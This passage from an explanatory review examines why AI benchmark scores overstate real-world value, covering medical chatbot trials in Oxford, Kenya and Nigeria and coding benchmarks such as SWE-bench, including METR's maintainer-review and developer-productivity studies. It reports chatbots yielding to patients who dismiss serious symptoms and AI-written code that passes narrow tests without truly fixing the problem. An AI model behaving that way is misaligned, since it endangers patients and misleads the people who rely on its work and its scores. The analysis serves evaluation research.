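The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves and showed participants only the resulting screens, so missing information and confusing conversations can't explain why ChatGPT failed to help. A general unwillingness to take advice from software can't explain it either, since people did follow Ada. In separate interviews, some users complained that the systems gave generic responses or too much information. The experiment, which took place in March 2024, didn't test whether patients can answer Ada's questions correctly, but it suggests that whether people follow advice depends on the system as well as the user. Developers may therefore be able to recover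 some of the 30 points by changing how a chatbot presents its advice.

### When the model has to ask

Models can also lose accuracy when they have to gather information, even when no patient is involved. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) showed this with the records of 2,400 people who had come to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis (an inflammation of the bowel) or an inflamed gallbladder.

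In one version of the test, the models received all the information they needed at once. In the other, they received only the history of the patient's illness and had to request physical examinations, laboratory results and scans before giving a diagnosis. The average accuracy of Llama 2 Chat fell from 58.8% to 45.5%. Accuracy also fell for two related models, from 67.8% to 54.9% for OASST and from 65.1% to 53.9% for WizardLM. The models often gave a diagnosis too early. Clinical guidelines call for a physical examination for all the conditions tested, but WizardLM requested the results of one in only 63.9% of cases.

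The models also had trouble using the information they had. They usually did best when they were given the history and the result of only one type of examination, and did worse when they were given everything. Changing the order of the same facts moved Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by as much as 18 points. Facts that arrive in pieces and in no particular order seem to be harder for a model to use, which may explain why the models in the Oxford figures did worse over a whole conversation than on a single message, even though a conversation gives a patient more chances to add details.

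The exact scores are now out of date. Data rules stopped the researchers from sending hospital records to companies such as OpenAI, so they tested only models based on Llama 2, which were already weaker than the best available. Even with all the information, these models scored 16 to 25 points below doctors on a sample of 80 patients. The comparison between the two versions of the test is still useful because it compares each model with itself, and having to ask for the information was enough to lower scores by 11 to 13 points.

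### Do newer chatbots solve the problem?

OpenAI responded to the Oxford trial by pointing out that it had since retired the model in the study. A spokesperson told reporters that newer models are significantly better at answering health questions, and that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. The objection is serious because all three of the trial's chatbots are several generations old, and Andrew Bean, the lead author, thinks chatbots should ask questions. But both claims come from OpenAI, and a count of follow-up questions doesn't show whether they are the right questions or whether users make better decisions afterwards.

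More medical knowledge alone would not have helped much with naming conditions, because the models in the trial already got 95% of the full scenarios right. A study at Pennsylvania State University also gives some reason to doubt that extra medical training would solve the problem. ICT&health's *AI-chatbots schieten nog tekort als digitale dokters* reports that 34 people put 212 health questions to four older models, and doctors judged 76% of the answers accurate. When the researchers gave the models additional medical textbooks and guidelines, reviewers did not prefer the new answers, and for two of the models they preferred the original ones.

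Advice on where to seek care had much more room for improvement, and recent systems still make dangerous mistakes with it. OpenAI launched a consumer health tool, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports its answers to 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of emergencies it recommended care that was not urgent enough. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were almost 12 times as high when the description included friends or family who played down the symptoms. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.7 to 36.6, but even its lower end is a large effect.

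*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* later compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers, but all three models sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was. Neither of these tests involved users, so they can't show whether the evaluation gap has shrunk, but they do show that a patient who follows a recent chatbot's advice perfectly can still end up in the wrong place for care.

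Studies with users are more encouraging about the conversation itself. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 163 people took part in four studies of how people ask language models about their own health. The researchers built a chatbot that asks for context before it answers. In a randomised comparison, participants rated it more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their concerns than an ordinary chatbot, without knowing which one they were using. They also valued its questions when these delayed the answer by several turns, which counts against the worry that patients would become impatient.

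Laypeople's ratings are a poor proxy for the quality of medical advice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, but the laypeople liked all three about equally. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. The groups were small, but the result shows how a chatbot could become more accurate without its users making better decisions.

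Google tested a chatbot that took medical histories from 98 real patients in a clinic while physicians watched every chat, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The physicians never had to stop a chat on the safety grounds they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. With no stops in 98 chats, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. The results suggest that a chatbot can question real patients under close supervision, which is easier than advising people who are alone at home.

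None of these studies measured whether people who consult a 2026 model on their own choose the right care more often than people who don't. Such evidence is scarce. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review, found that research on how people respond to chatbots' advice about symptoms relied largely on what they said they intended to do, not on what they did. Newer chatbots probably lose less information than GPT-4o did, because they ask more questions. It is still unknown whether their users also notice and follow the right advice, and users' failure to do so was the largest single loss in the Oxford data.

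### Can simulated patients replace real ones?

Recruiting more than a thousand people for every new model would be slow and expensive, so many researchers have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this in the Oxford trial. The chatbots did far better with simulated patients than with human ones, and neither simulated users nor multiple-choice benchmarks predicted where conversations with people would fail.

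One likely reason is that simulated patients are too helpful. *VeriSim* (2026) criticises earlier simulations for using an idealised patient, who gives an accurate, coherent and complete history as soon as the chatbot asks. Studies that find simulated patients reliable may not detect this problem. *ProMed* (2025), which included a manual check of 50 samples, reports that simulated patients consistently gave relevant and factual replies. Those criteria measure whether the patient answers the doctor's question and sticks to the facts of the case. An idealised patient would easily meet them, while many of the Oxford participants, who left out facts or got them wrong, might not.

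Some of the failures appear when researchers make simulated patients less cooperative. In *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025), GPT-4o-mini questioned patients who at first simply held the information, then became more selective about what they revealed, and finally expressed themselves less clearly. As the patients became more realistic, the model collected less of the relevant information and made fewer correct diagnoses. The simulated patients in *MedPI* (2026) were confused by medical jargon and held back information from a doctor they didn't trust. GPT-5 did comparatively well with them but fell far short of the paper's standard for safety.

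A simulation can also expose a failure that the Oxford trial did not set out to study. Mediafax's *AI îi face pe plac pacientului* describes a British test of five free chatbots in 700 conversations with invented patients with signs of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The chatbots kept to their advice to see a doctor in all 350 conversations where the patient accepted it, but in only 225 of 350 (64%) where the patient played down the symptoms and refused tests. That fell to 32% for a patient who had fallen asleep while driving. The medical facts were the same in both versions, so the patient's attitude must have caused the change.

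This is good evidence that the chatbots can give in to a reluctant patient, but not of how often they do so in practice, because the researchers decided how many simulated patients would resist, and a simulation can't show how many real patients would. If 10% of real patients resisted, and the chatbots behaved as they did in the test, they would keep to the right advice in about 96% of conversations. If half resisted, the figure would be 82%.

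Researchers have to compare simulated patients with people to find out how realistic they are. Outside medicine, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria carry out tasks with an AI agent that simulated users had also worked with. It concluded that the simulated users were unreliable substitutes for people. In medicine, *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares simulated patients' dialogue with that of actors who play patients in medical training, and acknowledges that the actors are imperfect stand-ins for real patients. Such comparisons can help developers reject a simulation that sounds nothing like a patient, but they don't test whether a real patient would go to the hospital after the same conversation.

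## Do better clinical decisions on paper lead to healthier patients?

Clinicians should be better than the people in the Oxford trial at choosing which details to give a language model and at recognising its best suggestions, so a model might do more good when clinicians use it than when patients do. Researchers have tested this idea most fully with AI Consult, a tool used by the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health. One study counted errors in clinicians' notes, and a later randomised trial counted patients whose treatment failed.

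Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. As the officer fills in a patient's electronic record, AI Consult sends the text to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which checks it for problems. A green tick means the model found none, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. For serious concerns, a red message pops up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still makes every decision.

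Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives an example from Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi. She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, but a yellow alert from the AI tool about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest, where she heard an abnormal sound. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Cases like this show how the tool can help, but they don't measure how often it does.

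### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports 39,849 visits, although its two comparison groups total 39,579. The notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits were rated on a five-point scale by 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

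After a month for clinicians to get used to the tool, those who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%), in relative terms, than those who didn't. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, so the tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits.

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Two of them independently rated about a quarter of the visits, and their agreement on treatment errors was only 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement usually hides a real difference rather than creating a false one, so it is unlikely to explain the result. But the low agreement suggests that many of these errors were matters of opinion. OpenAI, which makes the model, also funded the study and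 took part in the analysis.

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered.

Whether patients later sought care outside Penda was also an unreliable sign of how good their care had been. Patients whose medicines the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to go elsewhere than patients who got only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had received the drugs they wanted. A clinic that treated fewer outside visits as a sign of better care could therefore reward bad prescribing.

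### A trial that followed the patients

The randomised trial began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They randomised officers rather than individual patients because an officer who learnt something from the tool with one patient could apply it to the next patient without the tool. This design is called cluster randomisation because it assigns patients in groups, here all the patients of one officer.

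The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians from a panel of six decided which reported events were failures. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which officers had the tool.

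Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Agweyu and colleagues report their main result as an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. With the tool they were 102/4,591, or 0.0222, and without it 94/4,560, or 0.0206. An odds ratio divides one by the other:

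0.0222 / 0.0206 = 1.08.

A ratio below 1 favours the tool. The raw figures are slightly worse for AI Consult, but the adjusted figure means the odds of failure were 23% lower with it.

Adjustment can reverse a result in this way if the two groups drew their patients from different clinics. Suppose one clinic treats sicker patients than another, and the tool reduces failures at both:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
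|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 failed (3%) | 8 of 200 failed (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 200 failed (0.5%) | 8 of 800 failed (1%) |
| Both clinics | 25 of 1,000 failed (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 failed (1.6%) |

The tool looks harmful overall only because most of its patients came from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

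The real groups were uneven too. The Zimmerman clinic accounted for 23% of patients in the group with the tool and 8.6% of those in the group without it, while the Pipeline clinic accounted for 1.9% and 13%. Agweyu and colleagues used a statistical model that allows each clinic and officer a different underlying failure rate, so that a clinic with frail patients or an unusually careful officer doesn't count for or against the tool. The adjusted figure is probably the better estimate, since chance may not balance the groups when there are only 103 officers. The effect is also in the same direction at 14 of the 16 clinics. But the adjusted figure depends on the model, and the reversal is a reason for some caution. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which readers could easily take to mean that fewer patients in the tool group had a treatment failure.

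### How many patients a trial needs

The confidence interval is wide, ranging from 45% lower odds of failure with the tool to 8% higher odds. Agweyu and colleagues estimate the likely effect as five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

They had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately

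n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which is an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real.

The formula gives about 2,300 patients per group for a fall from 2.0% to 1.0%, and about 73,000 for a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%. The second fall is one-fifth as large as the first, and because the formula divides by the square of the difference, the trial has to be more than 25 times as large.

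Clustering further increases the number of patients needed. One officer's patients tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information than a patient of a new officer would. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying their sample by 1.5. The same adjustment would bring the larger trial to about 110,000 patients per group. A trial the size of theirs would detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% only about one time in ten. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

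A fall that small could still be worthwhile. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so a drop of 0.2 percentage points would mean 800 fewer treatment failures. Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient in the trial. At that rate, 400,000 visits would cost $16,000, or $20 per failure avoided, excluding software, training and staff time. The trial's finding of no significant difference therefore doesn't rule out a small, worthwhile benefit, though the trial does make a halving of treatment failure unlikely.

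We would also expect a small effect if the tool reduced errors as much as the first study suggested. Raters found treatment errors in about half of visits, but treatment failed for only one patient in 50, so most of these errors can't have led to a failure within two weeks. Many patients had infections that would have cleared up anyway. If half of all visits contain a treatment error, and an error raises the risk of failure from 1.5% to 2.5%, the average risk is 2.0%. A tool that prevents errors in seven of every 100 visits would lower it to 1.93%, and a trial would need about 600,000 patients per group to detect that difference.

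The trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect. Officers with and without it worked in the same clinics and could share what they learnt. If the researchers reassigned largely the same officers after the first study, some in the control group may even have used the tool until a few days before the trial. Korom and colleagues had found signs that officers learn from the tool, since the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among those who had it. On the other hand, the researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the tool group and only 29 in the control group. Each group had about 100 failures, so a few unrecorded ones could have shifted the result.

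### How officers responded to the alerts

The trial confirmed that AI Consult improves notes. When the physician panel reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. The trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, or in how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure or began to treat it. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the model cost to run.

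The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts. It judged 918 of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered only 284 of these responses clinically justified. Many of the unjustified responses must have been partial, since only 232 were outright rejections. In those partial responses, officers perhaps corrected one problem and left another.

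Poor uptake therefore limits this tool much as it limits chatbots for patients, although Penda had already worked hard to persuade staff to act on red alerts. Better uptake would probably have improved the notes further. It is unknown whether it would have prevented treatment failures, because many alerts may have concerned problems that would not have harmed the patient within 14 days.

Officers also have good reason not to accept all of the AI's advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviews 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when 16 Kenyan primary care clinics were using an earlier tool. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, but they were not especially good at ignoring harmful advice. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, the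 clinician's first notes contained a risk that was absent from the final version.

### When reviewers see only the notes

Both Kenyan studies relied on reviewers who read about the patients but never met them. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) checked such reviewers against physicians who had examined the same patients, in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

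The study took place at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after reading a language model's feedback. An on-site physician then examined and treated each patient independently, so nobody's care depended on the model. Afterwards the physician rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. During the opening weeks, a software error always showed physicians the original plan first, so the researchers used only the later ratings.

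The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients in response to the feedback, and after 95% of the consultations they said the model had helped them provide better care. But the on-site physicians found an error in 64% of the unassisted plans and in almost as many of the assisted ones. A necessary medicine was missing from 38% of unassisted plans, and the rate was 2.5 percentage points lower for assisted plans. Assisted plans also included more tests that the physicians thought unlikely to be useful, about 10 per 100 patients instead of 8.

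Academic physicians who had not met the patients then read the notes for 59 of them. They found errors in 63% of the plans the health workers made without the model's help, and the share was 16 percentage points lower with it. For the same patients, the on-site physicians found errors in 93% of the unassisted plans, and the share was 4 points lower with the model's help, which was not a significant difference. The academic physicians also tended to judge the assisted plan less harmful, while the on-site physicians had no clear preference. The researchers chose these patients because the on-site physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had seen a large change between the two plans, so the percentages don't apply to patients in general. With so few patients, the size of the disagreement is also uncertain.

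Laboratory tests, which didn't depend on anyone's opinion, gave mixed results. After the model's feedback, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, but also one that would have been positive. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infections, and each set produced one positive result. About 4% of the added anaemia tests were positive, compared with 11% when the researchers broadly tested patients with relevant symptoms, so the model was poor at identifying which patients to test for anaemia. Its feedback also didn't significantly improve how well treatments matched the test results for the three conditions.

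Reviewers of notes can be misled because they see only what the health worker wrote down. Suppose a worker sees a child with a cough and doesn't notice that the child is breathing fast, a possible sign of pneumonia. The note describes a mild cough, and a plan of rest and fluids seems to fit. A model reading the note may suggest telling the parents when to come back, and a reviewer will reasonably prefer the revised plan. A physician who has examined the child will see that both plans miss the pneumonia.

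Incomplete notes were only part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues reran the model with the physicians' descriptions of the patients instead of the health workers', its advice on laboratory tests moved closer to what the physicians had done. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from theirs.

The health workers did little to filter the advice. The researchers used a second language model to classify the suggestions, and by its classification 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. Among those the health workers followed, the figure was 58%, only slightly better than if they had chosen at random.

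A tool can also improve the notes from a visit without changing the care given. By the end of the first Penda study, the median note was 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. If two officers ask about allergies and only one writes down the answer, a reviewer will find a fault in the other's work. Fuller notes may partly explain why errors in history-taking fell by 32% in that study, far more than errors in treatment.

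Reviewers may also judge notes by criteria similar to the tool's. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the visits, its ratings showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult, while physicians' ratings showed 12.7% fewer. The clinicians had been revising their notes in response to one OpenAI model, and another then graded the results. Korom and colleagues suggest that the gap may be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people work towards it.

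The on-site physicians in Nigeria could also be wrong. The academic physicians had more training, and the disagreement seemed to come mostly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The assisted plans did more to address the high blood pressure, which the academic physicians credited. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the on-site physicians may have thought the extra treatment was irrelevant to the patient's complaint or unlikely to work. High blood pressure can take years to cause a stroke, so the academic physicians may have recognised a benefit that neither an on-site rating nor a 14-day follow-up could confirm.

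### Better answers to written cases

Language models do best when they work from a written case and physicians grade the written answer. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan doctors on 507 written cases, or vignettes. Kenyan nurses wrote the cases to reflect their own work, and six experienced family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 in 11 areas. The study shares several researchers with the Penda trial.

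The models scored higher than the doctors in nine of the 11. For agreement with medical guidelines, the models' averages ranged from 4.25 to 4.72, compared with 2.86 for the doctors. For not leaving out critical information, the models averaged 4.16 to 4.68, compared with the doctors' 2.58. The cases came from the same country as the trial, so this benchmark is more relevant than a US licensing exam.

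But the conditions of the comparison favoured the models. The researchers told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare, and the doctors to answer as if advising a nurse, who wouldn't need every step explained. The doctors also wrote by hand, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Their median answer was 100 words, whereas the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. Longer answers leave out less, and the raters may also have recognised the models' answers by their length. At a normal reading speed, a nurse would need about four minutes to read a 1,015-word answer, and the median consultation in the Penda trial lasted 11 minutes.

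The raters agreed with each other only weakly to moderately, as in the first Penda study. Mwaniki and colleagues warn that the scores are not evidence of better performance with real patients. The benchmark and the trial can't be compared directly because none of the five models was GPT-4o. Still, a model seems able to give excellent written advice on Kenyan cases even when a tool based on a similar model makes no measurable difference to patients there.

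Part of the advantage can disappear when a doctor has to use the model. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% among those with a language model and 74% among those with only their usual resources. Because the cases were written, difficulty in gathering information from patients can't explain the small difference.

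### AI tools that have improved patients' health

Many trials of medical AI don't measure health. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, a review of randomised trials, includes one in which AI shortened heart ultrasound examinations by 1.3 minutes and let each operator do 2.6 more a day. These are proxy outcomes. A hospital with a long waiting list would value them, but patients benefit only if the extra scans find problems that doctors can treat.

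Some trials of AI tools other than language models have found improvements in patients' health. The internal medicine review also describes a randomised trial with 15,965 hospital patients, in which a model read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and warned doctors if a patient was at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without them. The reduction occurred mainly among patients the model had classed as high-risk. This makes it more likely that the warnings were responsible, since doctors received no warnings about the others.

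That trial had several advantages over Penda's. Deaths were about twice as common in it as treatment failures were in Kenya, and recording a death doesn't require a judgment call. The warnings also concerned a small group of patients in danger, whereas AI Consult checks every visit, including many by people who will recover whatever the officer does.

Other successful tools have been similarly narrow. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* includes a US study of 6,848 people with pneumonia, in which the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower with AI decision support. The review found a clear difference between tools built into clinicians' routine work and those that only issue passive alerts. But building a tool in is evidently not enough, since AI Consult runs automatically inside the patient record.

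Deciding in advance what staff should do with a prediction may help. *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* describes a Danish study of bowel cancer surgery in which a model sorted patients into four risk groups, each with its own set of preparations and care. Severe complications occurred in 19.1% of these patients and 28.0% of those who had standard care, though this was only a before-and-after comparison.

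A proxy outcome can also miss a benefit. *Integrating artificial intelligence into venous thromboembolism care* describes a randomised trial with 19,785 hospital patients, in which an AI system texted doctors when a patient was at high risk of a blood clot. Patients in the AI group developed 46% fewer clots in hospital. The share who received appropriate preventive treatment, which a reviewer of notes would naturally check, did not rise, so researchers who measured only that would have concluded that the system didn't work. The review attributes the lack of a rise to patient data being scattered across different sources. Use of mechanical methods of prevention did increase.

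## Do coding benchmarks predict useful software work?

The studies of clinical notes relied on physicians who often disagreed about what counted as an error. Software is easier to check because anyone can run a program and see whether it gives the right output, so we would expect a coding benchmark to come closer to measuring useful work than a medical exam does. If software also has a large evaluation gap, the gap can't be due only to the difficulty of judging medical care.

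### How SWE-bench scores a change

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, uses real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from an issue, usually a bug report or feature request, that the project's developers have already resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and it edits the code without seeing the tests that will determine its score.

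OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark grades each task with two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other passes both before and after the original fix, so a failure there means the model has broken something else. A model gets credit only if its code passes every test in both sets.

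Suppose users report that a calendar program crashes on 29 February. One test enters that date and checks that the program keeps running. Other tests check that ordinary dates still work. A model that stopped the crash by disabling date entry would pass the first test and fail the others.

Some of the original tasks were unclear or had unreliable tests, so OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that came out of this review. AI companies have since used it widely to report progress.

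### Would the projects accept the changes?

The maintainers of an open-source project review proposed changes and decide whether to merge them into the code. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a study in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether an AI or a person had written each change. METR's main analysis counted a change as successful only if it passed the tests and a maintainer would have merged it.

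Maintainers can also turn down good work, so METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted 68%. To correct for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose a model passes the tests on 70 of 100 tasks, and maintainers would merge 34 of its changes. The gap is 36 points, but dividing 34 by 0.68 gives 50, which reduces the gap to 20 points.

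In the real data, the average gap was 35 points before the correction and 24 after it. Even after the correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

The correction is sensible but imprecise. With only 47 human-written changes, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% acceptance rate runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's own intervals don't include this uncertainty. In the invented example, the corrected score could be between 42 and 62, which is still below 70. Some maintainers may have recognised the human-written changes, which were already part of their projects. That would have raised the human acceptance rate and made the models look worse by comparison.

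Maintainers rejected some changes because they were too long or ignored the project's standards, and others because they broke code elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a substantial share did not properly fix the issue even though they had passed the tests. This can happen because tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. If the calendar test uses 29 February 2024, a model can pass by handling only that date, and the program will crash again in 2028.

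The agents had only one attempt at each task, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. A maintainer who asks for a shorter function might get an acceptable one within minutes. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable changes, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The review was easier than usual in one way, though, because projects normally require tests and METR asked maintainers to overlook their absence.

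The benchmark was a better guide to which model was best than to how much work the models could do. METR estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time:

| Model | Judged by the tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
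| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on both measures, but GPT-5 fell from second place to joint last, and METR found GPT-5's code much weaker in quality than the Anthropic models' code. The exact order is uncertain because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate. The large drop in every model's time horizon is a more reliable result.

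Newer models may have narrowed the gap. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, said even a tenfold gap closes quickly when AI capabilities double every three to six months. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rate was improving more slowly than test scores, but this result depended on which models METR included.

### Correct work that fails the tests

A test can also fail a correct solution. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

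The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the issue. In one task, from a tool that checks Python code, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails immediately. In another task, from a mathematics library, the original developers had fixed three problems at once. The model receives a description of only one, but the tests check all three.

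The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where we would expect to find faulty tests. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If models could not solve any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Further gains would then show very little about whether models were getting better at software work.

Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it referred to a later version of the software, which had introduced a setting that the hidden tests required. With some prompting, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce original fixes or details of the task descriptions. Faulty tests lower scores and exposure to the answers raises them, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel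 out.

METR found only one issue out of 27 where the tests had rejected a change that maintainers would accept, which seems to contradict the audit. But METR examined particular changes, and a model can write a bad fix for a task that also has a bad test. METR's sample was also small and not random. One case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%, and at that rate METR would have somewhat underestimated how many AI-written changes maintainers would merge.

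OpenAI has an interest in blaming benchmarks for its models' failures, but its examples are public, so others can check them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, also labels it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI had previously estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But in July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

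Some SWE-Bench Pro tests were too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. OpenAI traces many of the faults to how such benchmarks are made. Developers originally wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after long discussion with colleagues, and had no reason to allow for other correct solutions.

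### A randomised trial with experienced developers

The merge study tested models working alone, but most developers work alongside them and can correct their mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether working with AI in this way saves time. In this randomised trial, also run by METR, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks from large open-source projects they already contributed to.

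Developers listed the tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Since developers defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. They also had to satisfy their projects' usual reviewers, and their recorded times included any changes made after review.

The researchers measured the effect as

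S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

A positive S means the work took longer with AI. The result was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. At the central estimate, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 119 minutes with it.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Machine-learning experts and economists were even further off, predicting average cuts of 38% and 39%. Screen recordings suggest that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They may have felt faster because they were typing less, though the study couldn't establish this.

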